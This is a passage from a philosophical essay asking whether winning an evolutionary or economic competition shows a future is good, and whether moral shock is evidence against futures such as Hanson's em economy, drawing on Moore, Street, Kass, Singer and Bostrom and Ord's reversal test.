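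The best reply is that people can bargain now, while they still have a great deal to offer. Bostrom suggests that advanced agents might be able to commit permanently to an alliance, perhaps by letting others scan their minds. Rival coalitions would then bargain for members before a conflict, and some less efficient agents could secure a lasting place on the winning side. Humans, who would start out owning nearly everything, could demand permanent protection in return for their resources or support.

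Keeping such a promise could require giving up very little. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. If a civilisation left the Earth alone, used the rest of the light and grew a billionth more slowly per generation as a result, a ruthless rival that began with 1 per cent of the population would need about 4.6 billion generations to reach half, or 88 million years at one generation a week. Competition would do little to eliminate this much kindness, but it wouldn't create any either. Someone would have to care about the Earth already or be bound by an earlier promise. Millidge therefore wants as many AI systems as possible to start out with good values, so that they can band together against the few that don't.

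The reply works less well for animals, or for the powerless digital minds that Anthis worries about, because they never have anything to bargain with. Kindness to digital workers would also require a far larger sacrifice. Giving an em one hour off in a 16-hour working day would reduce its output by about 6 per cent, which is some 60 million times the fraction that a civilisation would give up by leaving the Earth its sunlight.

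## Does winning the competition show that an outcome is good?

For well over a century, some writers have thought we should trust evolution, or even speed it up, wherever it may lead, rather than protect present values from competition.

### From Spencer to effective accelerationism

The English philosopher Herbert Spencer tried to base ethics on evolution in 1879. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology*, he believed that evolution was heading towards the greatest "totality of life", by which he meant long lives rich in thought, feeling and action. He expected it to culminate in "permanently peaceful societies" whose members helped one another, so by his standard Shulman's Locusts would be very poorly evolved. Darwin's theory, however, does not imply that evolution is heading towards any particular end.

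The French Jesuit and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, whose best-known book came out in 1955 after his death, also thought that evolution had a direction. He believed that consciousness had deepened as matter had grown more complex. He saw human thought as a separate layer around the Earth, and he expected minds to converge on a final unity, the "Omega Point", which he identified with God. He hoped that love would unite people while making each of them more fully a person.

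Since the 1990s, the British philosopher Nick Land has treated capitalism and artificial intelligence as a single self-improving process that uses human beings for a while and then leaves them behind. He argues that a mind devoted to making itself more intelligent would outcompete one devoted to anything else, and he doesn't regard human interests as a reason to stop it.

Effective accelerationism, or "e/acc", turned similar ideas into an internet movement. A pseudonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos introduced it in May 2022, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. Two months later, in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) tried to derive the movement's principles from physics. They argue that physics favours arrangements of matter that capture usable energy and turn it into entropy, which is roughly disorder. Living things do this faster by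 copying themselves, and intelligence helps them find more energy. They consider capitalism itself a form of intelligence because companies and states compete for resources, and they find the same idea in Land. Effective accelerationists want to follow the "will of the universe" by helping this process along. They feel no particular loyalty to biological bodies, and they expect free markets to beat central planners.

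Hanson defends a more cautious position in *Neo Social Darwinism*. His title uses a label that virtually nobody ever adopted with pride, according to the historian Robert Bannister in *Social Darwinism*. Hanson reports that only 10 per cent of the Twitter followers he polled favoured policies that resist Darwinian outcomes, but people who choose to follow him are not a representative sample.

People who welcome the process could be making any of four claims:

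1. Whatever wins is good by definition.
2. Winning is evidence of being good.
3. Our values came from selection, so we have no independent ground for opposing it.
4. Anyone who wants a value to last must make it competitive.

### Is winning what "good" means?

The philosopher G. E. Moore attacked evolutionary ethics in *Naturalistic Ethics*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). He pointed out that "survival of the fittest" means only the survival of those fittest to survive. If the Earth gradually cooled, a species we consider far lower than ourselves might outlive us, and Darwin's theory would explain that just as well. Many of Moore's contemporaries thought Europeans had displaced Native Americans because Europeans were a higher race, a claim Moore restated as "We can kill them more easily than they can kill us."

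Moore's best-known argument, the open-question argument, is about meaning. If "good" meant "victorious", asking whether a victorious civilisation was good would be as pointless as asking whether a bachelor is unmarried. But people can sensibly ask the question and disagree about the answer, so the two words must differ in meaning. Moore concluded that goodness is simple and that nobody can analyse it in non-moral terms. He accused people who tried of committing the "naturalistic fallacy".

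Hanson replies, correctly, that this charge is no more a criticism of his view than of any other concrete claim about where moral value lies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* notes that Moore also made the charge against hedonists such as Jeremy Bentham, who thought that only pleasure is good. But this means that victory, like pleasure, is not good by definition and needs some other support. A hedonist can appeal to what it is like to be happy or in agony, but it is harder to see what someone who thinks victory is good in itself could appeal to.

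The open-question argument also proves less than Moore hoped. People who understood the word "water" could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, and chemists later discovered that it was. Perhaps someone could similarly discover that being good and winning are the same thing.

The idea that winning shows an outcome is good would have to fit the clearest cases, and it doesn't fit one that Bostrom describes. If a plague killed all mammals, the germs would have proved fitter than the mammals, but their victory wouldn't be good. Bostrom says few people would openly argue that fitter agents deserve the world's resources. He uses the example to challenge vaguer ideas, such as deference to the natural order or a belief that might makes right.

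The germs' victory would seem no better if they could also live in soil for a billion years, which answers the objection that they would soon run out of hosts and die, and so wouldn't really have won. Counting only victories by intelligent beings is a reasonable restriction, but it makes intelligence part of what is good, so winning is no longer enough.

Biologists talk about success without implying that it is good. Desmond (2023), in *Future Human Success*, quotes a description of ants as "one of evolution's great success stories". He argues that population size and ecological dominance don't capture what people mean by human success, because a population could grow explosively while its members became more miserable. Growth can also cause later decline. Humans took 13 per cent of the world's yearly biomass growth in 1910 and 25 per cent in 2005, and a species that kept increasing its share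 could destroy what it lives on.

If a good outcome is defined as one that wins, the definition must specify when winning is judged. Dinosaurs dominated the land for more than 100 million years before most of them died out. By this definition, it is unclear whether their world was good until the asteroid struck or bad all along.

The definition also needs a set of rules because, as Bostrom points out, how a society is set up partly determines who is fit. Suppose uploads that outsource their thinking earn 110 units and self-sufficient uploads earn 100. The outsourcers will grow faster. But if outsourcers pay a 15 per cent tax, they keep only 93.5 units, and the self-sufficient uploads grow faster. Bostrom thinks it misleading to describe such a policy as helping the weak, because who counts as weak depends on the policy.

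An admirer of competition might answer that societies with different laws also compete, and that the best laws are the ones that win. But then a world government that abolished competition and lasted forever would be good by definition. Effective accelerationists dislike central control, so they would presumably reject this conclusion. They predict that central control will lose, but to reject the conclusion they would have to object to central control even if it won.

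### When does winning count as evidence?

The winners might still tend to be good, even if winning isn't what makes them good. Moore saw no fallacy in believing that evolution has been progress on the whole. But he insisted that this is a moral judgement which needs moral reasons, and that it doesn't imply that every change was an improvement.

How much we can learn from a victory depends on how the contest works:

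odds that the winner is good = odds beforehand × P(it wins if it is good) / P(it wins if it is bad)

Suppose a city has an even chance of being a good place to live, and it then outgrows its neighbours. The figures below are illustrative.

| How cities grow | Chance of winning if good | Chance of winning if bad | Chance that the winner is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| People move to whichever city they prefer | 60% | 20% | 75% |
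| Some cities happen to lie on a trade route | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| Ruthless cities conquer the others | 20% | 60% | 25% |

A city's growth is decent evidence that it treats people well if they can leave, but growth that depends on conquest can be evidence of the opposite. People who trust competition because markets have served customers well are relying on cases where customers could shop elsewhere. But in Hanson's race to the stars, the winners are whoever devotes the most resources to speed, and nobody at an oasis gets to choose between them.

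Moore is right that we have to judge what is good before we can use evolution as a guide to it. He thought this made evolution nearly useless as a guide, because by the time we had worked out what is good and shown that evolution tends to produce it, we would hardly need one. This seems too strong, because a person who knows what makes cities pleasant can learn something about a city they have never visited from the fact that people flock to it.

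Moore reads Spencer as usually holding that pleasure is the only good and that more evolved conduct produces more of it. Spencer supported this by arguing that evolution produces more life and that life is pleasant on balance. Moore replied that more life need not mean more pleasure, because a small quantity of intensely pleasant life could contain more pleasure than a large quantity of life barely worth living. For example, one billion people with 10 units of pleasure each have twice as much in total as five billion people with 1 unit each. This is also a good reason not to judge a Malthusian future by its population.

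The *Notes* by Beff Jezos and bayeslord say there is no need to worry about "zombie" (unconscious) intelligences because conscious minds will outcompete them. If so, Bostrom's uninhabited society would lose to an inhabited one. But the *Notes* assume that consciousness appears once intelligence passes a certain threshold, and they do not explain why a network of unconscious modules could not do the same work with fewer resources. Physics doesn't show that conscious minds would win either, since an unconscious process such as a forest fire also turns usable energy into entropy very quickly.

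The prediction suggests that the movement values consciousness. A defender in *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* reports that Beff Jezos thinks a world with less consciousness would have less value. If so, he judges futures by how much consciousness they contain, and he welcomes competition because he expects it to produce more. Teilhard's optimism rests on the same reasoning. Both would have reason to oppose competition if they became convinced that the winners would be unconscious.

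The *Notes* also appeal to a theorem by the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher. In their version, a population's average fitness rises in proportion to the variance in fitness among its members. The *Notes* conclude that societies should preserve variety and avoid heavy regulation. Suppose half of a population of ems plays music and exactly replaces itself each generation, while the other half has given up music and grows by 20 per cent. After one generation, average growth has risen from 10 to about 10.9 per cent, as the theorem implies. But the share of ems that play music has fallen from 50 to about 45 per cent, so the population is losing both its music and the variety that raised its average fitness.

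Talking about what the universe wants makes it easy to confuse what is likely with what is desirable. One reader of the *Notes* asked Beff Jezos and bayeslord to imagine a doctor who could treat a woman's cancer but declines to because the universe wants her nutrients back in the soil. The doctor might be right that her body will return to the soil, but that doesn't justify refusing to treat her.

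Nature may not even favour development from lower forms to higher ones. Moore argued that past development was a "temporary accident" dependent on particular conditions, and that the same natural laws could produce decline or human extinction under different conditions. He suspected that people respect evolution because they imagine it is a law of nature, and respect laws of nature because they imagine that one of them guarantees progress.

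### Do the origins of our values matter?

Hanson thinks it makes much less sense to treat morals as independent of evolution now that we can see how each culture's morals arose through its own cultural evolution. In 2026 he compared resisting evolution to fighting God. Believers may say that God is too powerful to beat, and that any value that could justify the fight came from God. Hanson suggested that people should make peace with Darwin for similar reasons.

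Dismissing a belief merely because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. A man might learn that smoking is dangerous from a brother who only wants his cigarettes, but smoking is still dangerous. One reader of *Neo Social Darwinism* similarly argued that people learned physics through cultural evolution too, yet the facts of physics do not depend on how anyone learned them. A moral realist will say the same about morality.

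We don't owe loyalty to a process just because it gave us our values. In *Purposes*, an episode of the podcast Minds Almost Meeting, the philosopher Agnes Callard, talking with Hanson, compared evolution to a hill. The rounder stones roll to the bottom, and rolling makes them rounder still, but the hill isn't trying to collect round stones. She doubted that evolution can have goals any more than the hill can. Hanson answered that people do have goals, and that we should expect those goals to be the kind that evolution would produce.

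Hanson may well be right about that, but predicting what people will want does not show what they should want. His prediction that our descendants will come to value having descendants gives nobody a reason to value having them now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that several species have probably evolved a tendency to kill stepchildren. If humans had inherited this tendency, that would give them no reason to act on it, though it would give them a reason to be careful around their stepchildren.

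The appeal to origins also undermines support for selection, because effective accelerationists' values evolved like everyone else's. If evolved values can't justify opposing competition, they can't justify welcoming it either.

Origins do matter when they show that a belief had no connection with the facts. A woman who discovers that her bathroom scales always show 70 kilograms no longer has reason to trust the reading, although she might weigh 70 kilograms. Street (2006) argues in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* that moral realists are in a similar position, meaning by this people who believe that some things are good or bad independently of all our attitudes, including those we would have after reflection.

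Street starts from the claim that natural selection has had an enormous indirect influence on what people value. It shaped basic tendencies, such as the urge to protect one's children, which in turn shaped our considered judgements. If we had evolved more like lions, whose males often kill cubs that are not their own, we would probably view infanticide very differently. Street then asks realists how this influence is related to the independent moral truths they believe in.

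If selection shaped our values without any relation to moral truth, relying on those values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. We might arrive, but only by luck. A realist could answer that careful reflection lets us correct our values. Street replies that people can only test some of their value judgements against others, so if selection corrupted all of them, it also corrupted the ones we would use to make corrections.

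Realists could instead claim that selection favoured ancestors who could recognise moral truths. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and thinks there is a much better one. The judgement that we should help those who have helped us may work like the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot surface. It links a situation to a useful response, and would have been just as useful if there were no moral truths. She thinks this explanation is simpler and clearer, and explains more about why people hold these particular values. So realists must either accept that most of their moral beliefs are probably wrong or defend an inferior account of evolution.

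Realists have several replies, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes:

- David Copp argues that moral truths concern the rules that societies need for stable cooperation and peace. Selection among social creatures would then tend to produce roughly true moral beliefs.
- David Enoch suggests that survival and reproduction are in fact good. Beliefs that promoted them would often be true, even though selection had no access to moral truth.
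- William FitzPatrick denies that evolution influences moral beliefs as thoroughly as Street assumes. People may believe that human trafficking is wrong because they have understood what makes it wrong.

Street answers that Copp's theory seems plausible to us only because we have evolved minds, and the same worry applies to Enoch. FitzPatrick's reply is stronger, because some moral beliefs, such as some people's belief that everyone should stop having children, are very hard to explain as products of selection. But it is unclear how many of our moral beliefs came from independent reasoning, and FitzPatrick's account of them assumes that there are moral truths to find.

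None of these positions supports deferring to the winners. Street rejects realism and holds that what is valuable depends on the attitudes of the people who value it. On that view, people can oppose a cruel future on the basis of their own idealised values. The fact that those values evolved doesn't undermine them, because there is no independent truth they could fail to match. Copp and Enoch come closest to approving of whatever survives, but Copp's standards include peaceful relations with other societies, which a conquering power maximiser would not have. A realist who became a complete sceptic would also have to doubt that winning is good.

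### Advice for anyone who wants a value to last

A person can reject all these arguments and still accept the main proposal in *Neo Social Darwinism*. Suppose someone wants to promote X long after their death. They must do something now that will last, or lead to other things that last, and still tend to promote X. Natural selection is our main theory of what lasts and spreads, so it can help them choose. Hanson adds that the people most likely to promote X in future are probably similar to the person promoting it now, so one common method is to help such people multiply.

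Someone who loves choral singing and wants it to last could leave recordings, but these might end up in an archive that nobody visits. It might work better to make singing part of a way of life that spreads for other reasons, such as a religion whose members have large families. Even Moore accepted that understanding evolution can help with such questions, by helping people work out what they can achieve and how. He only complained that writers on evolution and ethics rarely settled for this modest role.

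Hanson accepts that natural selection is a guide to means and that people remain free to choose their ends. But he expects that, for most aims, evolving well will matter so much that it "will seem a lot like an ultimate end". Many people would probably see it that way, but that doesn't show that they would be right.

The difference becomes important when a value has to change in order to compete. Suppose one community sings every day and stays the same size, while another of equal size sings once a week and grows by 1 per cent per generation. After 100 generations, the growing community is 2.7 times as large but still does less than half as much singing. Its total singing catches up after about 196 generations, or some 4,900 years. If it had given up singing to grow faster, it would never catch up. Someone who cared only about winning would prefer that version, but a lover of choral music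 would gain nothing from its success.

The advice also depends on competition continuing. Hanson grants that people might influence the distant future by living very long lives, making durable objects or arranging long-term contracts, but he thinks these methods currently have little long-term effect. He counts lasting religions and organisations as part of cultural evolution. A singleton, or machines that could preserve their makers' values exactly and defend themselves, might let a value last without having to compete.

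Hanson thinks an evolutionary analysis doesn't obviously recommend war, racism and genocide. Victims and their allies may retaliate, and the victims might have been more useful as partners. It can also be a good cultural strategy to keep one's principles even when breaking them would bring a gain. But he can't promise that the analysis will never recommend such things, just as an economist can't promise that economic analysis will never recommend an unpleasant policy. He adds that cultural evolution may continue long after anyone's principles have disappeared. Someone who opposes genocide for its own sake can follow his advice about nearly everything else and reject it on genocide, even if this makes their principles less likely to last.

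## Is moral shock evidence that an outcome is wrong?

If winning doesn't make a future good, people need another test, and the quickest is whether it shocks them. Shock is evidence that something is wrong only if wrong things cause it more often than harmless ones do, so its strength depends heavily on how often harmless things shock people. If people recoil from 90 per cent of harmful new practices and 60 per cent of harmless ones, their shock raises the chance that a practice is harmful from 50 per cent to 60 per cent. If they recoiled from only 10 per cent of harmless practices, it would raise that chance to 90 per cent.

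### Can horror know more than argument?

In *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, the American bioethicist Leon Kass (1998) defended horror as a moral guide after scientists in Scotland produced Dolly the sheep, a clone of an adult ewe. Most people found the idea of cloning a human being revolting but couldn't say why. Kass grants that "revulsion is not an argument" and that people now calmly accept some things that once repelled them. But he thinks that in crucial cases repugnance expresses a wisdom that people can't fully articulate through reason. Few people could give an argument as strong as their horror at incest between a father and a consenting daughter, the mutilation of corpses or the eating of human flesh, and Kass denies that this makes the horror suspect. He treats widespread horror as prima facie evidence, which stands until someone answers it, and places the burden of argument entirely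 on those who want to dismiss it.

People can be right to feel that something is wrong before they can explain why. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is getting worse before she can point to a symptom. She has cared for thousands of patients and has usually found out whether she was right. Nobody has had such practice with human clones, let alone ems. The comparison therefore supports people's horror at familiar cruelties more than their horror at ways of life that nobody has tried.

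Besides appealing to repugnance, Kass argues that cloning would confuse a child's identity, turn having children into a kind of manufacture, and give the makers despotic power over the person they made. The last worry applies even more strongly to Hanson's em economy, because a human clone would begin as a baby with a life ahead of it, while a spur's working life is over within a day. Someone worried about the makers' power can ask whether the spur agreed to this and whether it could change its mind, and those questions would matter even to a person who felt no repugnance.

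A more modest view is that moral intuitions, meaning immediate judgements about particular cases, are data that any moral theory must account for. Caplan, discussing Kass's essay for Econlib (2009), called himself an ethical intuitionist and said that moral theories should begin with simple concrete cases. Cameron (2014) defends a "moderate" version, in which moral knowledge must rest at least partly on intuitions but any intuition may be mistaken. In the method that the philosopher John Rawls called reflective equilibrium, people revise their theory to fit their considered judgements, give up some judgements that no plausible theory fits, and continue until the two agree. On this view, the intuition that it would be wrong to fill the galaxy with tormented workers is strong evidence against any theory that recommends doing so.

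### Intuitions from a smaller world

In *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), the philosopher Peter Singer rejects the comparison with science. A theory of gravity has to explain why apples fall, but he argues that a moral theory has to answer what people should do and need not explain why they think as they do. Singer thinks the best answer could conflict with all their ordinary intuitions. He distrusts those intuitions because of where they came from. Street used a similar point against moral realism in general, while Singer uses it against particular intuitions and hopes to keep others.

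One of his examples comes from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who told people about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who sleep together once on holiday. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people quickly said this was wrong. Some mentioned inbreeding, then remembered the contraception. Others suggested the siblings might be hurt, although the story made clear that they weren't. Many ended up saying they couldn't explain it but just knew it was wrong.

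This seems to count against Kass, who uses incest as a leading example, but people may have been judging the risk that Julie and Mark took. A driver who races through a village has done something wrong even if he hits nobody.

The incest taboo is also harder to explain away as an instinct than it seems. According to a popular theory, people evolved an aversion to sex with anyone they grew up with. Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, points out that the taboo is about siblings rather than childhood companions. It also condemns other people's behaviour, while the aversion affects only a person's own. Anyone who uses the aversion to debunk the taboo has to explain how one became the other.

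Singer's main example is the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Most people say it is right to divert it onto a side track where it will kill one person, but wrong to stop it by pushing a large stranger off a footbridge. The psychologist Joshua Greene scanned people's brains while they considered such cases and found that areas associated with emotion were more active when the case involved hands-on violence. The minority who approved of pushing the stranger took longer to answer, which suggests they had to overcome a first reaction. Singer called these results preliminary, and *Fresh Air?* mentions that later research led to a slight revision.

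Singer attributes the difference to how our ancestors lived. They lived in small groups, where violence meant hitting, pushing or strangling, and they evolved strong reactions to it. They had nothing like a switch that kills at a distance. Singer thinks it doesn't matter morally whether a way of killing was possible a million years ago.

If Singer is right, our emotions are badly suited to judging a power-maximising civilisation. We would probably react strongly to a guard beating a prisoner, but feel little about a line of code that made a billion minds miserable. His argument therefore gives us reason to distrust a lack of shock as well as shock itself.

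### What survives debunking?

In Econlib's *Evolution and Moral Intuition*, Caplan replies that evolution also favours the beliefs that life is better than death and happiness better than suffering. Creatures that disagreed would soon have died out. Hardly anyone gives up these beliefs after learning that evolution favours them, and Singer relies on them as much as anyone. Caplan recommends reviewing a suspect belief calmly and keeping it if it still seems right. He thinks the belief that pushing an innocent man to his death is wrong may pass this review as easily as the belief that suffering is bad.

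Singer doubts that the judgement that five deaths are worse than one is a product of evolution, because evolution gave people little concern for strangers as such. He suggests that this judgement comes from reason. But Cofnas offers a possible natural explanation for belief in universal benevolence, the principle that everyone's good matters equally, and argues that even a possible explanation is enough to debunk that belief. Singer has also relied on more ordinary intuitions. *Is It Reasonable to Rely on Intuition in Ethics* (2015) notes that his argument for famine relief starts from the judgement that a man should save a drowning child even if it muddies his suit.

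Even a successful debunking would leave open whether the shocking thing was wrong, just as the woman with the faulty bathroom scales might still weigh 70 kilograms. Mogensen (2014), in *Evolutionary debunking arguments in ethics*, distinguishes reasons that undercut a belief by weakening its support from reasons that rebut it by supporting its opposite. If evolution explained our horror at ending spurs, the horror would be weaker evidence that ending them is wrong, but the explanation would give us no reason to end them.

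Mogensen thinks the common evolutionary arguments for doubting our moral beliefs fail, but he defends one based on accidents of ancestry. Whales have horizontal tails because they descend from land mammals whose spines flexed up and down as they ran. Fish have vertical tails and swim just as well. If our moral outlook reflects similar accidents, minds with another history could be equally thoughtful and recoil from different things. This seems a stronger reason to doubt our response to wholly artificial minds than our response to ems, which would inherit human reactions.

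### Is disgust a special case?

In *Hiding from Humanity* (2004), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum criticises disgust. She argues that it concerns contamination and reminders that we are mortal animals, and that people have often directed it at groups they wanted to keep down, including Jews, women and gay men. She trusts indignation more, because it concerns harm or injustice, and people can discuss whether any harm occurred. Her criticism applies much more to revulsion at the idea of minds in machines than to anger at the mistreatment of those minds.

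Some psychologists have reported that unrelated disgust, such as from a foul smell, makes people judge wrongdoing more harshly. Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined 50 studies of this effect in 2015. They found that disgust made judgments harsher by about 0.11 standard deviations, but the effect disappeared when they corrected for the tendency of journals to publish positive results. In one well-known experiment, 57 people had a bitter, sweet or neutral drink before rating misdeeds, and those who had the bitter drink gave the harshest ratings. When eleven research teams repeated this with 1,137 people, they found little or no support for the effect.

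These results make it harder to dismiss moral shock as a misdirected physical reaction, but they don't settle the dispute between Kass and Nussbaum. Both are interested in disgust at the act itself, such as feeling sick on hearing about torture, rather than disgust from an unrelated source like a bad drink.

### Practices that changed sides

In the past, people were often not shocked by practices that most people would now find horrifying. In ancient Greece and Rome, parents could leave unwanted babies outdoors to die. Aristotle recommended a law against raising deformed children, and he also defended slavery.

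People in the past would be equally shocked by some of what we do. Medieval Christians condemned lending money at interest, which millions of respectable people now pay on their mortgages. Kass's example of mutilating a corpse might once have included surgically removing a dead donor's kidneys. Kass himself argued in 1972 that "babies without sex" would undermine marriage. The teaching notes *Leon Kass, The Wisdom of Repugnance (1997)* put the number of American babies born through assisted reproduction at over 50,000 a year.

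Even intuitions that philosophers consider decisive can fade. Singer notes that in 1907 Hastings Rashdall thought he could refute the view that only pleasure is good by pointing out that it couldn't explain the value of sexual purity. Few philosophers would now base an argument on that intuition.

Singer also mentions Herodotus's story about the Persian king Darius, who asked some Greeks how much money would persuade them to eat their dead fathers. They said that no amount would. He then asked the Callatians, an Indian people who did eat their dead parents, how much they would accept to burn them, and they begged him not to speak of such a thing. The story counts against Kass's confidence about eating human flesh. But both peoples agreed that children should honour their dead parents, and this shared concern is better moral evidence than their horror at each other's funeral customs.

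Kass would answer that people can stop being shocked without learning anything. He quotes Dostoyevsky's Raskolnikov: "man gets used to everything—the beast!" This is a fair warning, so it matters why a reaction faded. Many people feared that children conceived in a laboratory would be unhealthy or unloved, and they stopped worrying once they had met some. But a prison guard may stop being disturbed by prisoners' screams just because he hears them every day, without learning anything that should reassure him.

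Reactions to cruelty could also weaken if life became harsher. The philosopher Michael Huemer argues that many cultures have moved towards liberal values because people came to recognise that those values are correct. Cofnas suggests instead that liberal values spread because they serve many people's interests and because people in safe, prosperous societies find it easier to empathise with others. If so, a Malthusian future could reverse the trend without anyone discovering a flaw in liberalism, and its inhabitants' lack of horror would be weak evidence that their world was good.

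### Could we be missing something now?

Williams (2015) argues in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* that our society is probably committing some great wrong without knowing it. He defines a moral catastrophe as serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many people share responsibility, and he thinks almost every past society was guilty of one. The Romans, for example, were proud of abolishing human sacrifice while they kept slaves and crucified people. Williams doubts that we are the first generation to get everything right, because the first generation to do so will probably have parents who got nearly everything right.

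His other argument is about the number of ways to go wrong. A society might be mistaken about animals, abortion, prisons, foreign wars, aid to the poor or its duties to future people, and on many of these issues it could err in either direction. Suppose there are 15 independent issues, and we are 95 per cent confident about each that we aren't making a catastrophic mistake. The chance that we are right about all of them is

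0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46,

so there is a 54 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe.

The 54 per cent figure depends on how likely each mistake is and how often the mistakes occur together. The chance of a catastrophe would be only 5 per cent if all 15 always occurred together, and 75 per cent if no two could. Williams expects the true chance to be higher than 54 per cent, because a full list would be much longer and some mistakes exclude each other, such as punishing criminals too harshly and too leniently. But a reader who thought each of 15 independent issues carried a 1 per cent risk would get an overall risk of only 14 per cent. The historical argument gives some reason to think this reader is overconfident.

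Williams addresses his argument to moral realists, though someone who ties right and wrong to idealised values could accept most of it. The argument implies that a lack of shock is weak evidence of innocence, since most people who take part in a catastrophe feel nothing unusual. It also implies that something shocking about a future civilisation could correct one of our mistakes. A slave owner, for example, might have been horrified by a world in which his grandchildren worked alongside former slaves.

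Because we don't know which mistake we are making, Williams recommends faster intellectual progress and institutions that can change course. His example is the Corwin Amendment, which the United States Congress passed in 1861 but the states did not ratify. It would have barred the federal government from abolishing slavery and blocked later amendments on the subject. Williams argues that even supporters of slavery should have opposed it, since they might have been wrong. The same reasoning gives us grounds to fear any civilisation that could never reconsider its aims, even if nothing else about it shocked us.

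### Attachment to the familiar

People can also recoil from a future mainly because it is unlike the present. Experiments based on a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick suggest that this tendency may be strong. In 1974 Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they wanted while they floated in a tank. Most people say they wouldn't plug in, and many philosophers have concluded that people value contact with reality as well as pleasant experiences.

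In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the question. In his scenario, as The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, a man comes to your door and explains that, because of a mistake, your whole life so far has been a computer program. He asks whether you would like him to unplug you. De Brigard told different groups of students different things about their real lives.

| What the students learned about their real life | Would stay | Would unplug |
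|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 54% |
| They were in a high-security prison | 87% | 13% |
| They were rich artists in Monaco | 50% | 50% |
| It was not at all like their life so far | 59% | 41% |

If people cared above all about reality, large majorities should have unplugged, at least when prison wasn't waiting for them, and if they cared only about pleasure, most should have chosen Monaco. De Brigard concluded that many people prefer the life they already know. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he adds that risk aversion may also play a part, and points out that people find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life.

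His groups were small, and the reversal wasn't exact. People who left the machine might lose every friend they had ever known, which is a good reason to stay. Basil Smith's 2011 experiments suggested that this difference made the attachment to the familiar look stronger than it was. *Experience Machine Survey* (2012) used a closer reversal, in which unplugging gives people the life of their dreams, just as plugging in does in Nozick's version.

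The philosopher Dan Weijers changed Nozick's experience machine scenario one step at a time. Removing distracting details increased the share of people in favour of the machine by 16 percentage points. Asking them to choose for a stranger added another 12, and making neither option the stranger's existing way of life added 12 more. So attachment to the familiar seems to explain part of the usual reaction against the machine, but less than a third of this 40-point change. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* also discusses some philosophers' doubts that untrained people's answers are a good test of the argument.

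Readers who object to the em world mainly because its offices and gardens aren't real can test that objection by asking whether someone who had always lived there would want to leave.

### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, offer a way to check for status quo bias, which they define as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the existing state of affairs. They cite a survey of Californian electricity customers, some with a reliable supply and others with a less reliable but cheaper one. Researchers offered both groups six combinations of price and reliability. About 60 per cent of each group chose what they already had, and only about 6 per cent chose what the other group had.

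The test has four steps:

1. Take a quantity that someone thinks it would be bad to increase.
2. Ask whether it would also be bad to reduce it.
3. If they say yes, ask why the present amount should be the best one.
4. If they have no good answer, suspect status quo bias.

Bostrom and Ord reason that a quantity can take many values, but few of them are "local optima", from which a small change in either direction makes things worse. The present value could be one of these only by luck or for some reason. Their main example is intelligence. Many people fear the effects of making everyone cleverer, yet hardly anyone wants to make everyone duller. This reverses the burden of proof that Kass proposed, because people who recoil from both changes must justify their reaction.

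People can have good reasons to oppose a change in either direction. Evolution may have made the ratio of heart size to body size about right, for example. A change may cost too much to carry out, as switching to metric units might in the United States, or its risks may outweigh its possible benefits. People may also have moral duties that don't depend on consequences, which the reversal test can't fully assess. Bostrom and Ord accept that it could be reasonable to oppose making everyone four inches taller, since clothes and buildings fit people of the present height.

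Kass considered a similar challenge from a friend, who asked whether he would defend asexual reproduction if humans had always reproduced that way. Kass answered that human life couldn't have arisen without sex. That may be true, but his answer doesn't apply to ems, which would already have human minds and would reproduce by copying themselves.

Longer working hours are a good test case, since Hanson's ems might work 12 hours a day. Suppose a woman works 8 hours a day and thinks 9 would be worse. Asking her about a 7-hour day helps test whether she is just attached to her current hours, though the test is less conclusive for larger changes. If she would welcome 7 hours, her objection to 9 isn't just attachment to 8. If she would reject 7 as well, she might explain that she needs the money but also wants to see her children in the evening. That is a good reason for her to prefer 8 hours, but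 it may not apply to an em, which might have no children and need little rest.

Bostrom and Ord add a Double Reversal Test to account for the drawbacks of change itself. They imagine that a poison in the water dulls everyone's mind and people restore their intelligence with a permanent gene therapy. Years later the poison starts to disappear, so everyone will become cleverer than they were before the poisoning. It would be absurd to add more poison to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord conclude that people would have had good reason to want the therapy even if the poison had never existed.

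The same test applies to the em economy. Suppose competition makes all ems work for as long as they can stay alert, which is 8 hours a day. A software fault cuts their alert time to 4 hours, and the ems install a permanent patch that adds 4 hours back. When the fault later disappears, they can work for 12. If the extra hours replaced friendship and music and produced only more copies, the ems would have good reason to remove the patch. If they loved their work, removing the patch would seem as strange as poisoning the water. So the objection to a 12-hour day is much stronger if the work is a burden than if the workers would choose it for its own sake.

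### When should shock count for more?

Shock is stronger evidence when it persists after we know exactly what the outcome involves, because ignorance is then less likely to explain it. It also counts for more when people in very different cultures share it, and when they can name what is wrong, such as suffering or betrayal. Finally, it should persist when we imagine that the outcome is already the status quo. The table applies these checks to five features of the futures described earlier.

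| Feature | Full description | Shared across cultures | What is wrong | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torture of simulated hostages | Shock remains if they can suffer | Likely where people see them as victims | Suffering | Shock remains, since less torture would be better |
| 12-hour working days | Depends on whether workers enjoy them | Uncertain | Exhaustion and lost time with friends | Shock remains if workers would welcome shorter days |
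| Ending spurs | Depends on whether they agree and what they lose | Unknown | Possibly death | Uncertain, since ems used to spurs might not want to give them up |
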